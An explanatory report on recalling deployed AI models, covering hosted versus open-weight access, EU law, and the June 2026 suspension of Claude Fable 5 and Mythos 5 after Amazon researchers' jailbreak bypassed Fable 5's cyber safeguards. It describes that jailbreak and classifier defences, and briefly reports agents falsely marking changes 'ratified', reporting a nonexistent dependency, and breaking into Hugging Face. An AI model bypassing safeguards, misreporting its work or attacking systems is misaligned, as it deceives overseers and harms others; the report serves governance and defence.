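# Recalling a deployed AI model: how it is done, under what law, and what it costs those who depend on it

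## What it means to recall an AI model

To recall an AI model is to withdraw, partly or fully, temporarily or permanently, a model that people are already using. Developers do this when a model behaves badly or when someone finds a way around its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks). Governments can also press for a recall or order one. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer after a US export control order. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

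The word "recall" comes from product safety, where it means getting a product back from its buyers. It fits AI awkwardly because most people who use a model have never had a copy of it.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users send requests and get answers over the internet.

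Several parties can stand between the model and the person using it. The developer trains the model. A cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI may also run it and sell access to its own customers. A software company then builds an application, such as a contract checker, that sends requests to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The lawyer who uses the contract checker may not know whose model it relies on. The chain is much shorter for ChatGPT, since OpenAI both develops the model and runs the application.

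A recall is possible because every answer requires fresh computation by the model's host, however many intermediaries stand between the host and the user. The host can therefore recall the model by no longer answering requests, without collecting anything from users. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed what Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google currently offer and found that all four have at least part of an "off-switch": ways to slow a customer's requests, suspend an account or retire a model version. Ansari rates this as usable now, provided whoever runs the model cooperates, but found none of the survey's twenty control mechanisms adequate against a capable state running the model for its own ends.

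The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model after release. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. It can take down the original file, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that there is no way to roll back every copy already made and no guarantee that users will adopt a fix.

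In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it would have had to ask people to switch.

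A model can also cross the line during its life. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). For eleven days Moonshot could have recalled Kimi K3 completely. After that it could only close its own service. (Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home, so publication did not put a working copy in every hand. It did put one within reach of anybody with enough hardware.)

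### The range of measures

Switching a model off is the bluntest thing a developer can do, and there is a good deal short of it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early and still useful inventory for hosted models. They sorted the options into limits on users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its features, limits on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Arranged roughly from mildest to most severe, with rollback added as a step of its own, the options look like this:

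| Measure | What the developer does | What users have left |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | Blocks certain requests or answers, such as code that looks like malware | Everything the filter lets through |
| Limits on use | Caps the number of requests, removes a feature such as web browsing, or bars high-stakes applications | The same model, with less they can do with it |
| Limits on users | Bans particular people or groups, or keeps only an approved list | Full access for some, none for others |
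| Rollback | Replaces the model with an earlier version of itself | The older version |
| Suspension | Switches the model off but keeps it intact | Other models, until this one returns |
| Withdrawal | Ends availability with no plan to restore it | Other models |
| Deletion | Destroys the weights, backups included | Other models, with no way back to this one |

Developers can combine these. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people are using a model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The developer limits requests per hour for everyone except customers, such as emergency services, that it has approved in advance because lives may depend on them. It lifts the cap some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

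Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a clever enough prompt may still draw it out. Rolling back to an older version helps only if that version lacks the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues allow for pulling earlier versions too when this is uncertain. Users can't at first tell a suspension from a withdrawal, because the difference lies in what the developer intends and whether it keeps the weights. Deletion is permanent, so the developer can't bring the model back if the alarm proves false.

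The ranking is also an average over users, and it can be badly wrong for any one of them. A filter on security questions makes no difference to a novelist, but it may remove the only part of the model that a security researcher finds worth paying for. Anthropic said that many users of Fable 5 had complained that its safeguards were too broad.

Most models are withdrawn through retirement, which is scheduled and announced in advance. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications cope with retirements, reports that Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access on the day the government's letter arrived.

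### "Recall" and "withdrawal" in EU law

European Union law defines "recall" and "withdrawal", first for ordinary goods and then for AI. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the general law on consumer product safety, defines a recall as any measure aimed at the return of a product that a consumer already has. A withdrawal stops a product that is still in the supply chain from going on sale. A manufacturer would recall a toaster that is already in someone's kitchen but withdraw one that is still in a warehouse.

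The EU AI Act's *Article 3* keeps this pair of terms but widens the first. Recalling an AI system can mean having it returned to the provider, but it can also mean "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of a system already available to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI in a professional capacity. Recalling a hosted model relies almost entirely on these two additions, because deployers never received a copy they could return, but the provider can still disable the model's use.

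The Act's definition of withdrawal is harder to apply to a hosted model. It covers measures to keep a system "in the supply chain" off the market, but a hosted model has no copies waiting to be sold. The nearest equivalent is probably refusing new customers, or new software companies that want to build on the model, while continuing to serve existing ones. If the provider cuts off the existing ones too, that is a recall under the Act, even if the provider calls it something else. In everyday use, and in the table above, "withdrawal" means permanently ending a model's availability, which in EU terms would normally include a recall.

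Both definitions are for an AI *system*, and under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a model alone is not a system. It becomes one when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Yet *Article 93* gives the European Commission the power to ask a provider to "withdraw or recall the model", and Article 3 does not define those terms separately for models. The sensible reading is that the same idea carries over, with "disabling the use" again the relevant part. Recital 97 also counts access through an API as one way of placing a model on the market, alongside downloads and physical copies, so a provider could hardly argue that a hosted model was never on the market because no copy was distributed.

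### Why it is unlike recalling a car

When a carmaker recalls a car in the United States, it reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes to the owners by first-class mail within 60 days, and offers a free remedy. The owners then have to bring the car in, and many don't. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers cars and light trucks that the major manufacturers recalled between 2018 and 2022. About five quarters after a repair became available, owners had brought in 62.1% of them. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), which covers vehicles of every type, gives an average completion rate of 73.4% for recalls issued in 2024. Owners can't always get the repair right away. In about a fifth of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025, the final remedy took more than two months to arrive, and in 41 cases it took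 more than a year. In the EU, an estimated third of consumers keep using a recalled product after seeing the notice, according to *The New General Product Safety Regulation* (2021), a European Commission factsheet.

These delays keep dangerous products in use, but they also mean that a recall rarely leaves people without something they depend on. The owner of a car with a suspect airbag can still drive to work, at some risk, and choose a convenient day for the repair.

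Users cannot choose to keep a hosted model after a recall. Once the host stops serving it, the recall's completion rate is close to 100%, and it can reach that level within minutes. Careful users and criminals lose the model at the same moment. Software companies have long protected themselves from unwelcome changes by "pinning" a component, which means continuing to use the old version. *When the Model Retires* points out that nobody can do this with a hosted model, and that every request fails on the shutdown date.

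Products with an internet connection fall in between. Carmakers now fix some defects with over-the-air software updates. When Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones began catching fire in 2016, the company could send warnings to the phones and eventually disable them, but owners still had to hand them back. The US recall rate reached 97%, according to Consumers International's *Rapid recall*.

Restoring a hosted model can be as quick as removing it, because the weights still exist and no replacement parts are needed. Deciding to restore it can take far longer; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed off until the end of June. Switching a model off also doesn't undo what it has already done. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, points out that biased decisions and dependent workflows can outlast the system that produced them. If a model has sorted loan applications for six months,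 the refusals still stand after it is gone, and the bank may no longer have the staff to sort the next batch by hand.

### Who depends on a model

A model's dependents, the people and organisations that rely on it, fall into four broad groups, and each group loses something different in a recall.

- Cyber defenders, who find and fix flaws in software and protect networks, stand to lose a tool that Anthropic described them as using every day, while attackers may carry on with other models.
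- Businesses stand to lose the working parts of their own products, since an application built on one model can fail along with it.
- Governments stand to lose a security tool on another country's decision: allied states were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when the June order came, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts, and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation in that position can be "unplugged overnight".
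- Individuals stand to lose something they are used to and sometimes attached to, as with the users in the Keep4o movement, the subject of *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), who rallied around GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

These losses tend to grow with time. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that dependence would deepen as more people adopted a model and put it to more sensitive uses, and that customers and shareholders would then resist any restriction more strongly. They thought an abrupt shutdown could kill people in some industries. They still wanted developers to keep the ability to shut a model down abruptly, because testing before release will miss some problems, and some of those may be catastrophic. A developer or government that discovers such a danger late therefore faces a harder choice, because more people rely on the model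 and leaving it on may also be more dangerous. When is a recall worth the harm it causes, and what reduces that harm?

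## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The order of 12 June 2026 was the first time the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Officials acted because of a reported flaw in one model's safeguards, which they considered grave and Anthropic considered minor. Whether the recall was worth the disruption depends largely on how serious the flaw was, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

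### One model with two sets of safeguards

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the general public with cybersecurity safeguards in place, and Mythos 5 without them to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Anthropic split Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the model is very good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities (mistakes in a program that an attacker can use) better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

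Fable 5's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. The older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, but reported at launch that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

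Anthropic never promised that the safeguards would stop everyone. Before the launch, it invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it aimed to make such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch them in time.

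Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But relations were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic and the administration then quarrelled over the Glasswing list. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when asked, according to a source close to the company, but relations had already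 suffered. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

### From Amazon's report to the Commerce letter

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

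Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported.

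Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls), later played down the calls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, adding that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a US official also said the government ran its own tests, though it would have had only about a day to run them before the order.

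On Friday 12 June, the government pressed Anthropic to take the models down, but they stayed up. Accounts of that day differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

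The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Bloomberg published it four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out what is in it. It was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It named both models and required a licence before Anthropic could send them abroad or release them to a foreign national anywhere. The definition of a foreign national covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, which took in some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but it did not explain what the military-intelligence use was. Kessler said that other departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign off on it. (Whether export law reaches this far at all is a separate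 dispute.)

The letter took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. Under its terms, Americans could keep using both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night and said the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

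The switch-off took Anthropic a little over four and a half hours. Willison (2026), a software developer, timed it with a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. At 9:57 pm Eastern Time, the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. A minute later, the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Tom Brown, a co-founder, went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. By Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked and the controls were still in place.

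Outsiders had little information about the order. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, and a customer sued. On 18 June, six days after the order took effect, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would have to happen for it to lift the controls.

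In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy a series of agencies. According to a US official who spoke to Axios, the company believed it had already dealt with the problem and was only fine-tuning, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, told it that its changes weren't good enough. The official said Anthropic then made more changes, which agency heads approved one after another.

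Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed barred. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

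Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. That makes sense if vetting users keeps Mythos 5 safe. But it is then harder to see why a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to the suspension of Mythos 5, since nobody with access to Mythos 5 needs to jailbreak Fable 5. One possible explanation is that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos, according to a source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

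On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 was not fully restored. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it, the company was still working with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have it.

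### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar" who still advised the administration, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. On 13 June he wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials similarly claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities.

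Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement of 12 June. It said that it had seen the technique find a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government had offered only verbal evidence.

People familiar with Amazon's concerns give an account somewhere in between. They said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that Amazon worried Fable 5 would write proofs of concept, which are code that demonstrates a vulnerability is real. Security teams routinely write these to understand and repair flaws, but an attacker can use them as a starting point.

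One outside expert has spoken publicly about reading the report, which Anthropic gave her. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask, and the model had done what it was meant to do.

Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

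If the tests are sound, the Amazon researchers got nothing out of Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. But the tests don't fully answer the government's worry. An administration official had told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar set by Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can do the same easy tasks, because bypassing its safeguards only gives an attacker GPT-5.5's capabilities. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might give an attacker those of Mythos 5, even if the people who found the bypass didn't go that far.

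An experiment could settle this by taking vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and testing whether Fable 5 finds them when somebody uses the bypass. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons in its post all concern the tasks in Amazon's report. The government could also have run the experiment, and perhaps did, but neither Kessler nor the official who mentioned the government's tests described any results.

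Another piece of evidence favours Anthropic. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old ones, its assessment is very hard to reconcile with a workaround that opened the model's full cyber abilities. Confirmation from CAISI would be better evidence than Anthropic's account.

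Anthropic's own account also has weaknesses. The statement of 12 June mentions only finding and fixing flaws, and the exploit demonstration first appears in the post of 30 June. Guidelines that Anthropic published after the relaunch list developing exploits among the "high-risk" activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. So the safeguards probably did let through something they should have stopped, even if Haiku 4.5 could manage that particular example. It seems fair to call that "minor", but not "entirely benign", a phrase the 12 June statement applied to some of the reported jailbreaks.

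### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Sacks's second charge was that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Amodei had declined. He wrote that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" and that the government imposed the controls "reluctantly". A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to the controls only when that failed, a remark that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reprinted.

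A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details of what was wrong. An official said Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached, but the source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Sacks conflated a request to pull the models with a request to fix them. Nobody disputes that Anthropic declined to pull them before the letter came. Whether it refused to fix them depends on what it could have fixed in 90 minutes, which was probably nothing that would have satisfied anyone. The eventual repair took more than two weeks, and federal testers rejected the first attempts. With that deadline, Anthropic's only real option was to take the models down.

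A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". The source has a point. Anthropic had spent months warning how dangerous a Mythos-class model could be in the wrong hands, and a voluntary pause might have let it decide when to restore access. But a developer that withdraws a product within 90 minutes of an unexplained phone call, whatever the reason turns out to be, sets a precedent that gives officials a recall power no statute defines and no court is likely to review. Anthropic has said that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and an unexplained phone call does not meet that standard.

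### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. If Anthropic's account of the flaw is right, ordinary programmers are getting a somewhat worse product so that Fable 5 will refuse requests that several other models fulfill.

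The company also made four commitments to the government. It will give designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. It will notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research. And it will work with the government and its competitors towards a common security standard. Some of this expanded the work Anthropic had been doing with federal testers for nearly two years.

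The first commitment resembles the voluntary scheme in an executive order of 2 June, under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. After the suspension, it is unclear how voluntary that scheme is. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global reported.

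Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. They don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can also report the jailbreak to other affected companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls this much more transparent than usual, but notes that the programme pays nothing and excludes other jailbreaks, such as those concerning chemical or biological weapons.

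### Would a severity scale have justified the order?

In June the two sides had no shared way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

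- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum gives the level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. An assessor may set the final level higher than the one the sum gives, but not lower.

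*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0. The level can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious before the flaw was disclosed in December 2021 but would not matter today, because any scanner can detect it.

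If Anthropic's replication tests are right, Amazon's finding involves no capability gain and rates CJS-0 on this scale. If Sacks is right, it would rate CJS-3 or CJS-4, because the capability gain would be at or near the maximum and breadth would also be high, since "full cyber abilities" covers a great many tasks. The technique also can't have been very hard to discover if Amazon had it within two days of the launch. The scale doesn't resolve the dispute by itself, but it reduces most of it to the testable question of how much capability the technique adds, and the only published tests put that gain at zero.

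An assessor who distrusted that result could still use the discretion to go higher, for example because a jailbreak has no near-term remedy. That argument would have been weak here, because Anthropic had a remedy that the government accepted in under three weeks.

The larger difficulty is that Anthropic wrote the scale. The rule that zero capability gain ends the scoring formalizes the argument Anthropic made on 12 June. The rule is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive from someone who had not just had two products suspended for lack of it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published by the think tank CNAS on 26 June 2026 while Fable 5 was still suspended, offers an independent check. It proposes that the government assess how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could reproduce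 it. Content already available elsewhere ranks lowest on danger. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would rank low on that criterion, as it does on Anthropic's own scale.

CNAS also links severity to a response, from patching the jailbreak, through wider corrections and checks on users' identity, to cutting off public access. For the most severe class in Anthropic's draft, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, the company promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately, but does not say that it would switch the model off. Read literally, Anthropic's scale would not have justified the order at any score. That is a defect, because a universal jailbreak of a Mythos-class model is surely a case in which a developer should at least consider a recall.

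On the published evidence, the finding warranted a patch. If the government had shown that the bypass gave users the abilities of Mythos 5, there would have been a good case for suspending Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed it. Even that would not have justified taking Mythos 5 away from the defenders who already had those abilities with the government's approval.

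## How access is cut, and what a recall cannot reach

The Commerce Department sent its letter only to Anthropic, but other companies ran some of the services that sold Fable 5. Each company had to change its own systems to switch the model off, and several left public records of when they acted and what broke.

### Stopping the model from answering

A developer can shut down a service it runs itself, but when another company hosts the model, it may have to ask that company to cut access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), had launched Fable 5 on both Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, and Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's own infrastructure. On the evening of the order, AWS posted that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. IsDown, which collects companies' status updates, has copies of that notice, in *Fable 5 and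 Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and of Anthropic's own, in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). A notice from APIYI, which resells access to models, shows the effect further down the supply chain (*claude-fable-5 supply paused*, 2026). Together with Willison's log, these notices give a fairly precise timeline.

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | The letter reaches Anthropic |
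| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts its notice about Bedrock |
| 9:57 pm | Willison's last successful API call |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's first failed call |
| 10:25 pm | APIYI reports failing calls to Bedrock and pauses its own sales |

Anthropic announced the suspension more than an hour before its API stopped responding to Willison's requests. The delay may only reflect the time it takes to change settings across a large service, and nobody has suggested that it did any harm. But if a developer were recalling a model because attackers were still using it, an hour's public warning would help the attackers finish, so the developer should stop the model first and post the notice afterwards.

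### Broken names, resellers and keys

Programs request a model by name, in this case "claude-fable-5", and after a recall that name no longer matches a model. Anthropic's API returned error 404, the web's standard code for something that doesn't exist, with a link to the company's statement. This response is abrupt but useful, because most software stops retrying after a 404 and anyone who reads the log can see what happened.

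Bedrock customers got a worse error. APIYI passed on a 500, the code for a server fault, with the message "Try your request again." Its software had already tried the maximum of three times. Programs commonly treat a 500 as temporary, so a recall that produces one sets off retries that can't succeed, and engineers may look for a bug that isn't there.

Every company that had built Fable 5 into a product then had to remove it. GitHub (2026) suspended it the same day across Copilot, its coding assistant, and left the other Claude models running. GitLab still listed Fable 5 in its model menu on 13 June. According to *Duo* (2026), a GitLab incident record, everyone who picked the model in GitLab's chat got an error, and error rates stayed high until engineers released a fix that removed the model from two services. After the fix, users still had to choose another model by hand.

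None of these companies could have planned for the date. *Claude Fable 5*, AWS's Bedrock documentation page for the model, gave 9 June 2027 as the earliest end-of-life date, but access lasted three days.

Revoking keys or closing accounts cuts off a user rather than a model. An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer, and it usually gives access to several models. If Anthropic had revoked keys on 12 June, its customers would have lost Opus 4.8 as well. Revoking a key is better suited to cases where the problem is one customer rather than the model, but it can still cut off too many people, because a reseller's single account may serve thousands. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), resellers and application builders have been able to attach an anonymised label for each end user to their requests since 11 November 2026. Google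 can then trace abuse to one person and leave the account's other users connected, provided the reseller labels its users honestly.

### Sending the work to another model

Someone also has to choose a replacement for the recalled model. The host can suggest one, as Anthropic did in its error message, but the application's builder or the user usually has to make the switch. Some tools switch automatically. JessYT, in *Claude Code Now Falls Back to a Backup Model*, describes a setting that Anthropic happened to add to Claude Code in the week of the order. The user lists up to three backup models, and the tool tries them in turn when the first choice is overloaded or unavailable.

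Automatic substitution lets work continue but hides the change from users. GitLab's users lost a few minutes and knew what had happened. O'Reilly recounts the opposite experience of Gene Kim, who has written several books on keeping large software systems running.

With Fable 5's help, Kim had built a personal archive of about 50 code repositories and 50,000 lines of code. A group of long-running AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, maintained it. On the evening of 12 June, two of the agents that made decisions dropped from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in mid-conversation. One kept signing its log entries "Fable" all day, and nobody noticed. The dashboard showed green while one agent published a change marked "ratified" that nobody had ratified and another confidently reported a software dependency that a glance at the list of files disproved.

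Opus 4.8 is a strong model and seemed the obvious replacement, but it failed, partly because of one out-of-date help message. The main tool in Kim's system wrongly reported that a certain command did not exist, and Opus stopped when it got that message. Fable 5 would look at the surrounding evidence, check the source code and run the command anyway. Kim did not know that his system had come to depend on this behavior, and he could not have learned it from benchmark scores.

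### Agents stopped halfway

An agent needs a response from its model for every step. When the responses stop, the agent halts after its last action, which may leave a task unfinished. For example, an agent moving customer records from one database to another could lose its model after copying half of them. If its owner restarts the job from the beginning, some customers may end up with two records.

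The recall also leaves the systems around the model running, because their timers, scheduled jobs and passwords are on the customer's machines, which the developer doesn't control. Kim shut down five timers on one agent, seven on another and a list of scheduled jobs, but a Claude Code job still started at three in the morning. He needed about three hours to get the system stable. He was helped by a set of documents that Fable 5 had written but never filed. They were about 80% finished, and two new Opus sessions could learn from them how the system worked. When the recall came, Kim was one day into a ten-day plan to produce those documents properly, because he had heard that the model would soon be going away.

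This is one enthusiast's elaborate hobby system, and most of Fable 5's users had nothing like it. But companies are building larger systems, and they cannot count on having a disaster recovery expert available when access is cut.

Users can also lose unfinished work. In *Cloud agent error*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user whose agent's remote machine had failed was told that changes not yet saved to GitHub were gone. A fault in Cursor's service caused that failure, but a recall could also interrupt an agent partway through a task. Saving the agent's work after each step limits the loss to one step instead of the whole run.

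Fully stopping an agent means cutting off its access to other systems as well as to its model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent was using. OpenAI has set up a similar system for its own agents since a group of them broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible when an agent may be attacking someone, but if the agent is in the middle of a payroll run, somebody should first work out what state a pause would leave the payroll in.

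### Keeping the weights, and bringing the model back

After users lose access, the developer still has the weights, and cloud companies may hold copies. Someone has to protect the weights from theft and, if the recall is a suspension, keep them intact. Investigators may also need them to reproduce the fault that caused the recall. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to preserve both the weights and the records of what the system did.

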